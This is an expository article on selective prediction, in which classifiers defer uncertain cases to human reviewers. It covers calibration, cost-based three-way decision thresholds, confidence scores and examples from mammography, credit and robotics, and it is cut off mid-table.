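# Selective prediction and deferral to humans as a safety measure for learned decision systems

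## What it means for a classifier to hand a case to a person

In selective prediction, a machine-learning classifier decides only the cases it is likely to get right, and a person decides the others. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as tumours into malignant and benign, or road signs by type. Ordinarily it returns one of those classes for every input, even an odd or unclear one. Selective prediction adds another possible output, "no decision", which passes the case to a human reviewer. This is called deferral. A decision the classifier makes without review is called an automated decision.

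In the Dutch breast cancer screening programme, for example, two radiologists read each mammogram, and fewer than one in a hundred shows a cancer. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center tested whether a model could take over part of the reading. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the results. The team ran the model on 41,469 old examinations from Utrecht, using half to set the thresholds and half to test the result. For each examination, the model estimated the probability of malignancy and how uncertain that probability was. When the uncertainty was low, a low probability counted as a normal result and a high one meant that the woman would be recalled for more tests. All other examinations went to two radiologists, as before. The model was certain enough to decide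 38% of the examinations. The combined approach detected 6.6 cancers per thousand, against 6.7 for the radiologists alone, and recalls stayed near 24 per thousand.

One woman in the data was 67 and had an invasive cancer. The model gave her examination a malignancy score of 40, too low for a recall if the model had been working alone. But its uncertainty was 0.86, which was over the limit, so the examination would have gone to the radiologists, who had both flagged it at the time. Another woman, aged 52, had an early cancer that the system would have missed, because her score was 30 and the uncertainty was 0.57, which counted as certain. This was the only cancer found at screening that the combined system would have missed because of a confident mistake by the model. The case was hard for people too, since one of her two radiologists had seen nothing wrong.

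In the 67-year-old's case, deferral turned a silent error into a visible request for help. A classifier's wrong answer looks like a right one, so whatever comes next in the chain will act on it, whereas people and machines can notice a missing answer and plan for it. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same aim in the terms of dependable computing, as converting content failures, where the output is wrong, into omission failures, where there is no output. For example, a car that cannot recognize a road sign can check its GPS data or alert the driver. The conversion is useful only if the surrounding system has a good response ready, which depends on the setting. A railway controller can treat repeated missing outputs from a component as a fault and bring the equipment to a safe state, but an aircraft in flight has to keep operating.

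Handing cases to a person does not improve the classifier itself. It also makes the classifier less useful, and one that defers every case is useless even though it makes no errors.

### Scores, thresholds and calibration

In *Abstaining Machine Learning*, Schuster (2024) explains the mechanics with a tumour classifier that uses only two measurements, the smallest perimeter of a cell nucleus and the proportion of concave points. Each tumour in the training data is a point on a chart, labelled by whether it turned out to be malignant or benign. In the simplest case, training searches for the straight line that puts as many points as possible on the correct side. The classifier then labels a new tumour according to the side it falls on. Without deferral, it does this even when the tumour is so close to the line that a tiny change in either measurement would flip the label.

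To defer, the system needs a confidence score for each input, in addition to the prediction, and a threshold to compare the score with. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, describe this as a pair of functions. One produces the prediction. The other returns 1 if the confidence score is above the threshold, in which case the system outputs the prediction, and 0 if it is not, in which case the system defers. A widely used score is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class. Some systems compute an uncertainty instead, as the mammography team did, and defer when it is high.

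Whoever builds or runs the system chooses the threshold. Khokhar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels a piece of network data as normal with probability 0.91. With the same classifier, the system defers this case if the threshold is 0.99 but uses the prediction if the threshold is 0.9 or 0.7.

A stated probability of 0.91 can be read as a 91% chance of being right only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all cases with a stated probability of about 0.91, about 91 in 100 predictions should be correct. Many classifiers are not well calibrated. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, notes that models trained on limited or noisy data can become overconfident, and Verboom writes that a malignancy probability is not always a good guide to its own certainty because of overconfidence in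 deep neural networks. Khokhar and colleagues found an extreme case, a decision tree that assigned probability 1 to every prediction, including the wrong ones, so that no threshold below 1 would make it defer any case.

Even if a classifier is poorly calibrated, a builder can find a workable threshold by trying several on labelled data not used in training, as long as correct predictions still tend to score higher than wrong ones. But the builder cannot choose 0.9 without testing it and assume that nine in ten automated decisions will be right.

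### Ambiguous inputs and unknown inputs

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two types of deferral, according to why the classifier may get an input wrong.

An ambiguous input is of a familiar kind, but its correct class is hard to tell. On the tumour chart, it lies near the line. Sometimes the classes overlap there, because malignant and benign tumours can have the same two measurements. In other cases the type of model is too limited, for instance when the true boundary is a curve and the designer allowed only straight lines. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that more training data of the same sort fixes neither problem. The mammography model was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts. These were probably ambiguous inputs, since dense breasts are not unusual in a screening programme.

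An unknown input, also called out-of-distribution or novel, is unlike anything in the training data. The training set may have missed a real situation, a sensor may have broken, conditions may have changed since the data were collected, or someone may have designed the input to fool the classifier. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a medical system that uses an outlier detector to hold back predictions for patients younger than those in its training data. The classifier may still be right about an unknown input, but good test results on familiar inputs give little reason to trust its answer.

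The distinction matters because a score that catches ambiguous inputs can completely miss unknown ones. Suppose a faulty instrument reports a nucleus perimeter ten times larger than any in the training data. On the chart, that point may lie far from the line on the malignant side, and a score based on distance from the line will then be close to its maximum. Neural networks can behave similarly. Khokhar and colleagues cite a result that a common family of them almost always gives high-confidence predictions far from the training data. Catching such inputs requires a different measure that compares them with the training data.

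How much a reviewer can help depends on why the classifier deferred the case. A person may find an ambiguous input just as hard as the classifier did, and looking again will not help if the data lack the information needed to decide. Review of ambiguous inputs helps most when the reviewer can get more information, such as another test or the patient's history. A broken sensor or an upside-down image, however, may be obvious to a person at a glance.

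### The four possible outcomes

Every input to a classifier that can defer falls into one of four cells. The table uses the categories of Khokhar and colleagues, with percentages from one of their experiments on detecting network intrusions. In the deferred row, "right" and "wrong" refer to the answer the classifier would have given if forced to decide.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Total |
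|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | A: correct and automated, 75.2% | B: wrong and automated, 2.5% | 77.7% |
| Deferred | C: correct but deferred, 12.5% | D: wrong and deferred, 9.8% | 22.3% |
| Total | 87.7% | 12.3% | 100% |

Three figures from the experiment fix all the others. The classifier was wrong on 12.3% of inputs before deferral, the system deferred 22.3% of inputs, and 2.5% of inputs still received a wrong automated decision. Four rates follow from the cells:

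- The deferral rate is the share of all inputs that the system defers: C + D, or 22.3%.
- Coverage is the share of all inputs that the classifier decides itself: A + B, or 77.7%. It is one minus the deferral rate.
- The residual error rate is the share of all inputs that the classifier decides itself and gets wrong: B, or 2.5%.
- Selective risk is the error rate among the automated decisions only: B / (A + B), which is 2.5 / 77.7, or about 3.2%.

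The residual error rate is easy to confuse with selective risk, and confusing them makes weak systems look better than they are. If a system defers 22.3% of its inputs at random, without a confidence score, its residual error rate falls from 12.3% to about 9.6% simply because it makes fewer decisions. Its selective risk stays at 12.3%, because the decisions it does make are no better than before. Selective risk falls only when the score tends to pick out the errors. In the experiment, selective risk fell by a factor of nearly four, so the score was picking out errors. The residual error rate is the right measure for estimating how many harmful errors will come out of a thousand inputs. Deciding whether to trust a single automated decision requires the selective risk.

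Cell C counts the unnecessary reviews. Out of a thousand inputs, the reviewers receive 223, and the classifier already had the right answer in 125 of those. An ideal system would defer only the 123 errors. How much unnecessary review is tolerable depends on the burden of a review compared with the harm of an error. That harm depends on the type of error, although a missed cancer and a needless recall are both "wrong" in the table.

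The accounts also leave out what happens after the hand-over. If the reviewers got one in ten of the deferred cases wrong, the classifier and reviewers together would be wrong on about 4.7% of inputs instead of 2.5%.

These numbers are harder to track in daily use than in testing, where labelled data makes all four cells visible. In daily use, the reviewers' verdicts gradually fill in the deferred row, but only as accurately as the reviewers judge. Nobody reviews the automated row, so cell B, which matters most for safety, remains unknown unless someone checks a sample of automated decisions or the errors come to light in some other way.

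### Two meanings of "reject"

In machine learning, to "reject" an input means to abstain from deciding it. Hendrickx and colleagues use the word this way, as do Khokhar and colleagues, so a "rejection rate" in their work is a deferral rate. A separate body of research on three-way decisions uses two thresholds to sort cases into yes, no and deferred, and there "reject" means to answer no. If a bank automates loan decisions, a rejected application in the machine-learning sense goes to a human analyst, who may well approve it, while in the three-way sense the bank has turned it down. A 20% rejection rate could therefore be the share of cases sent to people or the share refused, so comparing such figures across papers requires knowing which sense each paper uses.

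### From character readers to deep networks

The idea of deferral is nearly as old as pattern recognition by machine. In 1957 C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation published a design for reading printed characters damaged by worn type or electrical noise (reprinted in Agrawala, 1977, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*). The machine had one channel for each character and a "rejection channel" for characters it should not try to name, and one of Chow's design goals was the lowest possible error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimal rule for when to defer and a general relation between the error rate and the deferral rate. The rule defers when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold, and it assumes that the true probabilities are known. That assumption is reasonable for an ambiguous character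 but not for a mark that isn't a character at all. Methods for deferring inputs because they lie far from the training data came later, and Dubuisson and Masson (1993) is an early example.

Interest in selective prediction revived as machine learning spread into applications where errors have serious consequences. In 2010 El-Yaniv and Wiener analysed the trade-off between coverage and selective risk. In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv applied confidence thresholds to deep neural networks to keep selective risk under a chosen limit while deciding as many cases as possible. They published a network in 2019 that learns its predictions and its deferral rule together.

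All of these methods account for the classifier's performance but not the reviewer's. Ruggieri and Pugnana trace the next step, learning to defer, to a 2018 paper by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel. In this approach, the training data include the reviewer's decisions, and the system learns to estimate whether the classifier or the reviewer is more likely to be right on a given case. The system may then leave a case that is hard for the classifier with the classifier, if the reviewer tends to do even worse on similar cases.

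## Setting the thresholds from the costs of errors and of review

Someone who can put a cost on each kind of error and on a review can calculate which cases are worth deferring. For yes-or-no questions, one well-developed method is the three-way decision, which Yiyu Yao set out in a series of papers from 2009 on. It compares the probability p that the right answer is yes with two thresholds. The system answers yes if p is at or above the upper threshold, alpha (α), answers no if p is at or below the lower threshold, beta (β), and defers if p is in between. Yao calls these ranges the positive, negative and boundary regions.

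The thresholds are usually asymmetric, because a wrong yes and a wrong no rarely do equal harm. A bank loses far more on an unpaid loan than it does by turning away a customer who would have repaid.

### From six losses to two thresholds

*Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets* (Liu, Yao and Li, 2011) starts from a table with one loss for each combination of action and truth. Each loss is written as λ followed by two letters, the first for the action (positive, boundary or negative) and the second for the truth.

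| | True answer is yes | True answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Answer yes | λPP | λPN |
| Defer | λBP | λBN |
| Answer no | λNP | λNN |

In each column, deferring has to cost less than the wrong answer and at least as much as the right one. The expected loss of each action is then an average of its two entries, weighted by the probabilities:

- Answer yes: p × λPP + (1 − p) × λPN
- Defer: p × λBP + (1 − p) × λBN
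- Answer no: p × λNP + (1 − p) × λNN

The system should take whichever action has the smallest expected loss. Answering yes is at least as cheap as deferring when (1 − p)(λPN − λBN) ≤ p(λBP − λPP), and solving for p gives the upper threshold. Comparing deferral with a no in the same way gives the lower one:

α = (λPN − λBN) / [(λPN − λBN) + (λBP − λPP)]

β = (λBN − λNN) / [(λBN − λNN) + (λNP − λBP)]

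Comparing yes directly with no gives a third number, gamma (γ), which is the single threshold for a system that cannot defer.

The boundary region exists only if α is greater than β. That works out to this condition:

(λBP − λPP)(λBN − λNN) < (λPN − λBN)(λNP − λBP)

The left side of the condition contains the two extra costs of deferring a case the system would have got right. The right side contains the two savings from deferring a case it would have got wrong. If the condition fails, deferral is never the action with the lowest cost, and the system should use γ alone.

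The thresholds also limit the error rates. Every case with an automated yes has a probability of at least α of being a true yes, so on average no more than 1 − α of those answers should be wrong. Likewise, no more than β of the automated noes should be wrong. Yao, in *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*, therefore describes the pair as tolerance levels for the two kinds of error. Like selective risk, these limits apply to the automated answers, taken separately for yes and no, and not to all inputs. They depend on the probabilities being well calibrated, but hold even if a better classifier could tell more of the cases apart. A builder can also start with an error limit and look for thresholds that meet it, without specifying any costs.

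### A worked example

Suppose a wrong yes costs 100, a wrong no costs 10, a review costs 2, and correct decisions cost nothing. The units don't matter, since the formulas depend only on the ratios between these costs.

α = (100 − 2) / [(100 − 2) + (2 − 0)] = 98/100 = 0.98

β = (2 − 0) / [(2 − 0) + (10 − 2)] = 2/10 = 0.20

Without deferral, the system would answer yes above γ = 100/110, or about 0.91, and no below it. With deferral, at most 2% of the automated yeses should be wrong, but as many as 20% of the noes could be, because a wrong no costs less than a wrong yes. At a probability of 0.20, answering no has an expected cost of 2, the same as a review.

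As reviews become more expensive, the boundary region shrinks from both ends. If a review costs r, then α = 1 − r/100 and β = r/10, and the two meet when r is about 9.1. Above that, deferring any case costs more than letting the system decide, because even the most doubtful case, at p = 0.91, has an expected cost of only 9.1 without review.

This assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer instead says yes to 10% of the true noes and no to 5% of the true yeses, deferring a true no costs 2 + 0.10 × 100 = 12, and deferring a true yes costs 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.5.

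α = (100 − 12) / [(100 − 12) + (2.5 − 0)] = 88/90.5 = 0.972

β = (12 − 0) / [(12 − 0) + (10 − 2.5)] = 12/19.5 = 0.615

The table shows the expected losses for five cases, with the cheapest action for each kind of reviewer.

| Probability of yes | Answer yes | Answer no | Perfect reviewer | Fallible reviewer | Cheapest, perfect reviewer | Cheapest, fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
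| 0.10 | 90 | 1 | 2 | 11.05 | No | No |
| 0.50 | 50 | 5 | 2 | 7.25 | Defer | No |
| 0.70 | 30 | 7 | 2 | 5.35 | Defer | Defer |
| 0.975 | 2.5 | 9.75 | 2 | 2.74 | Defer | Yes |
| 0.99 | 1 | 9.9 | 2 | 2.60 | Yes | Yes |

The boundary region has shrunk from 78% of the probability scale to 36%, almost entirely at the lower end. At p = 0.50, the risk that the reviewer wrongly says yes now outweighs the cost of answering no. But the limit on errors among the noes has risen to 61.5%, so the system may refuse cases that are more likely than not to deserve a yes. A builder who finds this unacceptable has probably set the cost of a wrong no too low. The builder also has to measure the reviewer's error rates on deferred cases, since those may be harder than average.

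The boundary region can be much narrower than in either version of this example. Liu and colleagues calculated thresholds for several types of oilfield, where yes means investing and deferral means further analysis. The boundary region ran from 0.167 to 0.40 for one type and from 0.615 to 0.647 for another. With a 35% chance of oil, an investor using these thresholds would study a field of the first type further and drop one of the second.

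### Chow's rule as the symmetric case

Chow's 1970 rule follows if every error costs the same, every review costs the same and correct answers cost nothing. If an error costs 1 and a review costs r, the formulas give α = 1 − r and β = r, so the system defers whenever the likelier answer has a probability below 1 − r. With r = 0.1, it defers whenever that probability is below 90%.

The symmetric rule works for any number of classes, because the expected loss of predicting the most likely class is 1 minus its probability. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the general form, in which the system abstains when the expected loss of its best prediction exceeds the cost of abstaining.

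With two classes, review is worthwhile only if it costs less than half as much as an error, because the likelier answer is right at least half the time. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) studies the same limit in a scoring scheme for language models. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), so answering beats abstaining on average only if the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Jiang proves that in two-class problems abstention doesn't help for t up to one half. Above that, the gain depends on the kind of boundary the classifier has to learn. The analysis assumes that a perfect boundary exists and that the only uncertainty comes from limited training data. If the boundary is a single cut-off on one measurement, abstention lowers the risk by a factor that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − t). If it is a straight line on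 a plot of two measurements, as on the tumour chart, abstention lowers the risk only by a constant factor once the sample is large.

### Separate evidence for yes and for no

A single probability treats evidence for yes as evidence against no. Some versions of the three-way decision use two separate evaluations instead, one for accepting and one for refusing, each with its own threshold. The possible combinations, as *Three-Way Decisions-Based Conflict Analysis Models* (2019) sets them out, are these:

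| | Case for no is strong | Case for no is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Case for yes is strong | Defer | Yes |
| Case for yes is weak | No | Defer |

The boundary region now holds both cases with little evidence either way and cases with strong evidence on both sides. *Exploring Medical Data Classification with Three-Way Decision Trees* (Campagner, Cabitza and Ciucci, 2019) makes a similar distinction for medical data, where ambiguity can come from a lack of decisive information or from too much discordant information. A probability of 0.5 could mean either. Keeping the two scores separate would show the reviewer whether to order another test or find out why the existing ones disagree, but it requires building and checking a second score.

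### Deciding in stages

So far, we have assumed that one reviewer settles each deferred case. Yao (2013), in *Granular Computing and Sequential Three-Way Decisions*, describes a process in which the system reconsiders deferred cases with more information. The system first uses a coarse, easily obtained description of every case and decides the ones it can. The others move to the next level, where the system uses a more detailed description and a new pair of thresholds. At the last level, it uses a single threshold to decide yes or no for every remaining case. Doctors work in a similar way when they treat some patients at once, decide not to treat others and order tests for the rest. Yao suggests a higher α and a lower β at the early levels, because better evidence is still to come.

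The savings depend on how many cases the system can decide after a quick look. Suppose a quick look costs $1 and a full examination costs $10. Fully examining 1,000 cases costs $10,000. If all of them get a quick look and 200 also need the full examination, the total is $3,000. The savings disappear once 900 cases need the full examination.

Working in stages also changes the middle row of the loss table. The cost of deferring becomes the cost of getting the new information plus the expected loss of the best decision made with it, so a designer has to work backwards from the last stage. The example with the fallible reviewer was such a two-stage process.

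Yao traces the basic idea to the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. An inspector using Wald's test draws items from a batch of goods one at a time and, after each draw, calculates how much better the results so far fit a bad batch than a good one. The inspector rejects the batch if this value is above an upper limit, accepts it if the value is below a lower limit, and otherwise draws another item. Yao's process also postpones the decision between two thresholds, but it has a fixed number of levels, which can differ in the kind of evidence they use and the resources needed to get it. Wald's test allows any number of observations, all of one kind and with known probabilities.

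*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the scheme to robots that take spoken or written instructions. A language model estimates whether an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and the robot then executes it, asks a question or refuses. If it asks, it updates the estimate with the person's reply and must then execute or refuse. Derner's loss table assigns a loss of 20 to executing an unsafe instruction, 4 to refusing a clear one, 2 to asking about an unsafe one and 1 to asking about a clear one. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, then under Yao's formulas the robot should execute it if the probability that it is clear is above 18/19 (about 0.95) and refuse if that probability is below 0.40.

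Derner fitted the system on household instructions and compared it with three alternatives, including a prompt that stated the costs. Its average loss on new household instructions was 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the others. It executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, although that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. In two new robot domains, without refitting, its loss was significantly lower in only 9 of 18 comparisons but never significantly higher. Each decision took eleven runs of the language model instead of one.

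### Training "undecided" as an answer

A threshold is applied to the classifier's score and leaves the classifier itself unchanged. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argued in 2016 that this is usually not the best approach, as *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) recounts. If the probabilities are exact, taking the action with the smallest expected loss is optimal. But a linear classifier may make most of its errors far from its decision boundary, and then no threshold on distance from the boundary will pick them out. Cortes and colleagues proposed training two functions together, one to predict and one to abstain, which did better than confidence thresholds in their experiments.

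A simpler idea is to make "undecided" a third class with its own training examples. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained a small language model to answer YES, NO or TBD ("to be decided") about pairs of sentences. The answer is YES if the first sentence supports the second, NO if the first contradicts the second, and TBD otherwise. For example, a manager who approved one new project may or may not have approved all of them, so the answer is TBD. A model trained this way can learn to recognize such a gap in the evidence with confidence, while a yes-or-no classifier defers only if its probability falls in the boundary region.

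The model was right on 82.6% of 44,597 test pairs. It did worst on TBD, the class for cases it should defer. Of the 14,064 pairs in that class, it answered YES to 1,729 and NO to 1,143, so it made an automated decision on about a fifth of them. The mistaken YES answers had an average confidence of 0.74. When Chandrasekaran forced the same model to choose between YES and NO, its average score across the three classes fell from 0.83 to 0.49. This drop is not very informative, because a model that can't answer TBD must score zero on that class. The fair comparison would be with a yes-or-no classifier trained separately and given a threshold, which Chandrasekaran acknowledges the study lacks.

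Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, ran a fairer comparison, using language models that answer factual questions. They tested TruthRL, which trains a model with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, against a confidence threshold on the original model, without that training. They set the threshold so that both methods answered the same share of questions. TruthRL had the lower error rate. Averaged over three models and three sets of questions, 84.3% of the answers that TruthRL withheld would have been wrong, compared with 59.5% for a threshold on a simple confidence score and 84.6% for a threshold on a better score. With the better score, the threshold was as good as TruthRL at choosing when to abstain, and TruthRL's remaining advantage was that its training had made the model answer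 more questions correctly.

The researchers then trained a model only to answer accurately and added a threshold afterwards. Its error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage, although it was lower in only 17 of 27 comparisons. The threshold also let the builder control coverage. TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when the team retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. If the cost of a review doubles, a system with thresholds only needs them recalculated, whereas a system that has learned when to abstain may keep abstaining about as often as before. Chandrasekaran avoids part of this problem by keeping adjustable thresholds on top of the trained TBD class.

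*Ternary Decision Trees with Locally-Adaptive Uncertainty Zones* (Smits, 2026) builds the undecided zone into a decision tree. An ordinary tree splits cases at cut-offs, such as a blood pressure of 140, and each split treats 141 exactly like 180. Smits puts a zone around each cut-off. For a case inside a zone, the tree blends the answers from both branches and flags the result as uncertain. In theory, the zone should cover the cases where the chance of error exceeds the cost of flagging divided by the cost of an error, which is Chow's rule applied at each split. However, none of the five methods that Smits tests for setting the zone's width uses those costs as an input.

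On 71 datasets, the recommended method flagged 16.7% of cases and raised average accuracy on the rest from 72.2% to 74.0%. Another method reached 76.2% but flagged 71% of cases. The methods sometimes flagged the wrong cases. On German credit data, the recommended method flagged 48% of applicants, and accuracy on the rest fell from 71.3% to 68.1%. Smits also tested the methods on artificial data with a known rate of unavoidable error. The share of cases flagged ranged from less than a tenth of that rate to more than 15 times it. The error rate is only a rough guide to how many cases should be flagged, because only half of forced decisions are wrong where two classes are evenly mixed, but this is unlikely to account for such a wide range.

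Smits compared these trees only with ordinary ones that never defer, so the study doesn't show that zones work better than a threshold on an ordinary tree's probabilities. Zones may be most useful where a threshold can't separate the predictions, as in the tree mentioned earlier that gave every prediction a probability of 1.

### When the costs or the probabilities are wrong

Liu and colleagues name estimating losses as a main difficulty in applying the method. There is no agreed way to weigh a missed cancer against minutes of a radiologist's time. They list some approaches from other researchers. Herbert and Yao use a game in which each player represents a different measure of classification quality and moves the thresholds to improve that measure. This removes the need to estimate losses, but the thresholds no longer reflect how harmful an error is. Zhou and Li calculate thresholds for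 optimistic, pessimistic and middling views of the losses. Liu and colleagues themselves split each loss into a revenue and a cost, which suits investment decisions better than medical ones.

Derner more directly calls the loss table a statement of preference instead of an estimate, so it makes sense to try other tables, and Derner tests ten. In the worked example, α is 1 minus the cost of a review divided by the cost of a wrong yes. If the cost of a wrong yes could be anywhere from 50 to 200, α lies between 0.96 and 0.99. A builder can count the test cases that fall between those values, and if there are few, the disagreement over the cost hardly matters.

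Anyone judging an existing system can also run the calculation in reverse. If the system answers yes whenever the probability of yes is at least 0.90, its owner is treating a wrong yes as no worse than ten reviews. That would be hard to defend if a wrong yes could injure someone.

Wrong probabilities are a more serious problem, because they can go unnoticed. Suppose the classifier is overconfident, and only 90% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.98 are true yeses. The formula gives an automated yes at 0.98 the same expected cost as a review, but the real expected cost is 10, five times as much. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. These thresholds can correct for overconfidence about one class,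 but the builder has to fit them on labelled data, so they can fail when the inputs change. Derner cites a study in which recalibration on one domain made calibration worse in about a third of transfers to another.

A score can also be too coarse for the thresholds to work. Derner estimated confidence partly by sampling ten answers from the language model and counting votes. When all ten agree, an easy instruction and a doubtful one get the same probability. If that probability is below the threshold for executing, the robot never acts. This happened with two of the six model configurations when Derner used the vote alone. Adding graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk fixed it.

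None of these repairs handles unknown inputs. The boundary region lies between the two classes, but the tumour measured by the faulty instrument lies beyond one of them, so the system automatically answers yes at any reasonable α. Separate evaluations for yes and no would help only if each measured how closely the input resembles known cases of its class. An input that resembled neither class would then fall in the boundary region.

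### What rough sets add

The three-way decision grew out of rough set theory, which Zdzisław Pawlak introduced in the early 1980s. The theory groups objects that have the same description. If a table records tumours only as large or small and smooth or irregular, all large, irregular tumours form one group. A group belongs to the positive region if all its members are malignant, the negative region if none are, and the boundary region if it is mixed. This rule is too strict for most practical purposes, because it leaves a group with 49 malignant tumours out of 50 undecided. In Yao's version, the decision-theoretic rough set, a tumour in that group has a 0.98 probability of being malignant, and the loss table determines whether this is high enough to put the group in the positive region. Pawlak's theory is the special case where α is 1 and β is 0.

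Yao (2011) argues for this version mainly to other rough-set researchers, who had been using probability thresholds without clearly explaining where they came from or what the resulting rules meant. Yao explains both with the loss table and a rule from Bayesian decision theory, which is to choose the action with the smallest expected loss. Derner, who uses Yao's formulas, calls this rule classical. Applying it to the same six losses gives the same α and β without any rough-set theory.

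Rough-set theory therefore adds no new mathematics for setting thresholds. It has given researchers a shared vocabulary, and *Three-way decision in machine learning tasks* (Campagner, Milella and colleagues, 2024) reviews the theory's uses in areas such as handling missing data. Theory about learning from data came after the vocabulary. *Three-way Learnability* (Campagner and Ciucci) extends a standard theory of how classifiers learn from examples to classifiers that can leave cases undecided, and presents this as a first attempt.

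The older way of estimating probabilities, by counting past cases with the same description, makes gaps in the data obvious. If nobody has recorded a tumour with a certain description, there is no probability to calculate. A neural network, by contrast, returns a number for any input. But counting is rarely practical with precise measurements, because almost every new case would have a unique description.

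## Choosing a confidence score

Some ways of turning a neural network's output into a confidence score need no computation beyond the prediction itself, while others require training ten networks instead of one. The scores described here are for familiar inputs.

### Scores from a single network

The last layer of a neural network produces a raw number for each class, called a logit. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Three common scores use only these outputs:

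- The highest class probability is the probability of the predicted class.
- The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities or logits.
- The entropy is the sum of −p × log p over all classes. It is 0 if one class has probability 1 and highest if all classes are equally likely, so the system defers when it is high.

With two classes, the highest probability, the margin between the top two probabilities, and the entropy all rank cases in the same order of confidence. With more classes, the rankings can differ. Suppose one case has probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another has 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The highest probability is the same for both. The margin is 0 for the first case and 0.25 for the second, so a system using the margin would defer the first sooner. The entropy is 0.69 for the first and 1.04 for the second, so a system using entropy would defer the second sooner. If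 the probabilities are accurate, both predictions have a 50% chance of being wrong, and the highest probability is the right score when all errors are equally serious.

A builder can also train a second network to predict whether the first one will be right. Aldomà, Brando and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, built a chain of three road-sign classifiers, each with its own checking network. If the first checker is confident enough, the first classifier decides. Otherwise the image moves to the second pair and then the third, and the system defers it if all three checks fail. On 12,630 images, the first classifier alone was wrong 37.5% of the time. The chain deferred 28.0% of the images and gave wrong answers on 7.9%, so its selective risk, the error rate among the images it decided, was 11.0%. The error rate was 9.5% for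 decisions made at the first stage and 17.4% for those made later, since the later stages received only the images that the first checker had held back. The classifiers were weak, and the study doesn't compare the checkers with the scores above that need no extra training.

### Scores from several networks

A deep ensemble is a set of networks that start training from different random weights. The system averages their class probabilities and uses the highest average as the score. If the networks predict different classes for a case, the average spreads over several classes and the score falls.

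Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well. The ideal Bayesian prediction averages over all of them, in proportion to how plausible each is. This is impractical for a large network, so builders use approximations. An ensemble can count as one, and Monte Carlo dropout is another that takes less compute. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too much on any of them. If the builder leaves dropout on after training, each run uses a slightly different network, and the system averages the predictions from several runs.

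Rabanser takes a score from the course of training instead. Developers often save copies of a network, called checkpoints, while it trains. For each new input, the system compares every checkpoint's prediction with the final one and adds up the disagreements, with more weight on the later ones:

g = sum over all checkpoints of (t/T)^k × a

Here t is the checkpoint's number, T is the total number of checkpoints, and a is 1 if the checkpoint disagrees with the final network and 0 otherwise. The builder chooses k, and values from 1 to 3 worked best. With ten checkpoints and k = 2, a case with disagreements at the first two checkpoints scores 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A case with disagreements at the eighth and ninth scores 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45, so the system would defer it first. The idea is that predictions for easy cases settle early, while those for hard cases keep changing until late in training.

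On four sets of images, this score did better than the highest class probability and about as well as an ensemble of ten networks. Combining it with an ensemble did best of all. The costs compare as follows:

| Score | Networks to train | Runs per input |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, margin or entropy | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1, with dropout | Several |
| Checkpoint disagreement | 1, with saved copies | 10 to 50 |
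| Ensemble of ten | 10 | 10 |

Ten checkpoints were enough if the system deferred no more than 30% to 50% of cases. Someone who buys a finished model without its checkpoints can't use the method. Rabanser also warns that the signal weakens if training reaches almost the same solution at every late checkpoint.

### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can rank cases well and still be wrong as a probability. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of the cases it scores at 0.99, 80% of those it scores at 0.95 and 60% of those it scores at 0.90. It is badly overconfident, but a system that defers the lowest-scoring fifth of its cases will still defer the ones most likely to be wrong. But thresholds calculated from costs are reliable only if the probabilities are accurate.

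A classifier that is right on 88% of cases and assigns every case a score of 0.88 is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help a builder choose which cases to defer.

The two properties therefore need separate tests. One common measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated and actual accuracy across bins of cases with similar stated probabilities. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of confidence scores for images, reports both measures separately.

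Recalibration usually corrects the values of confidence scores but not the order in which they rank cases. As Rabanser points out, many methods preserve that order and so leave every ranking mistake in place. Fixing the order requires a different score or a better classifier.

### The risk-coverage curve

To compare scores, a builder can sort labelled test cases from most to least confident and calculate the selective risk at every possible coverage. Take ten cases, with errors at ranks 6, 9 and 10:

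| Cases automated | Prediction at this rank | Coverage | Selective risk | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | All right | Up to 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Wrong | 60% | 1/6 = 0.167 | 0.10 |
| 7 | Right | 70% | 1/7 = 0.143 | 0.10 |
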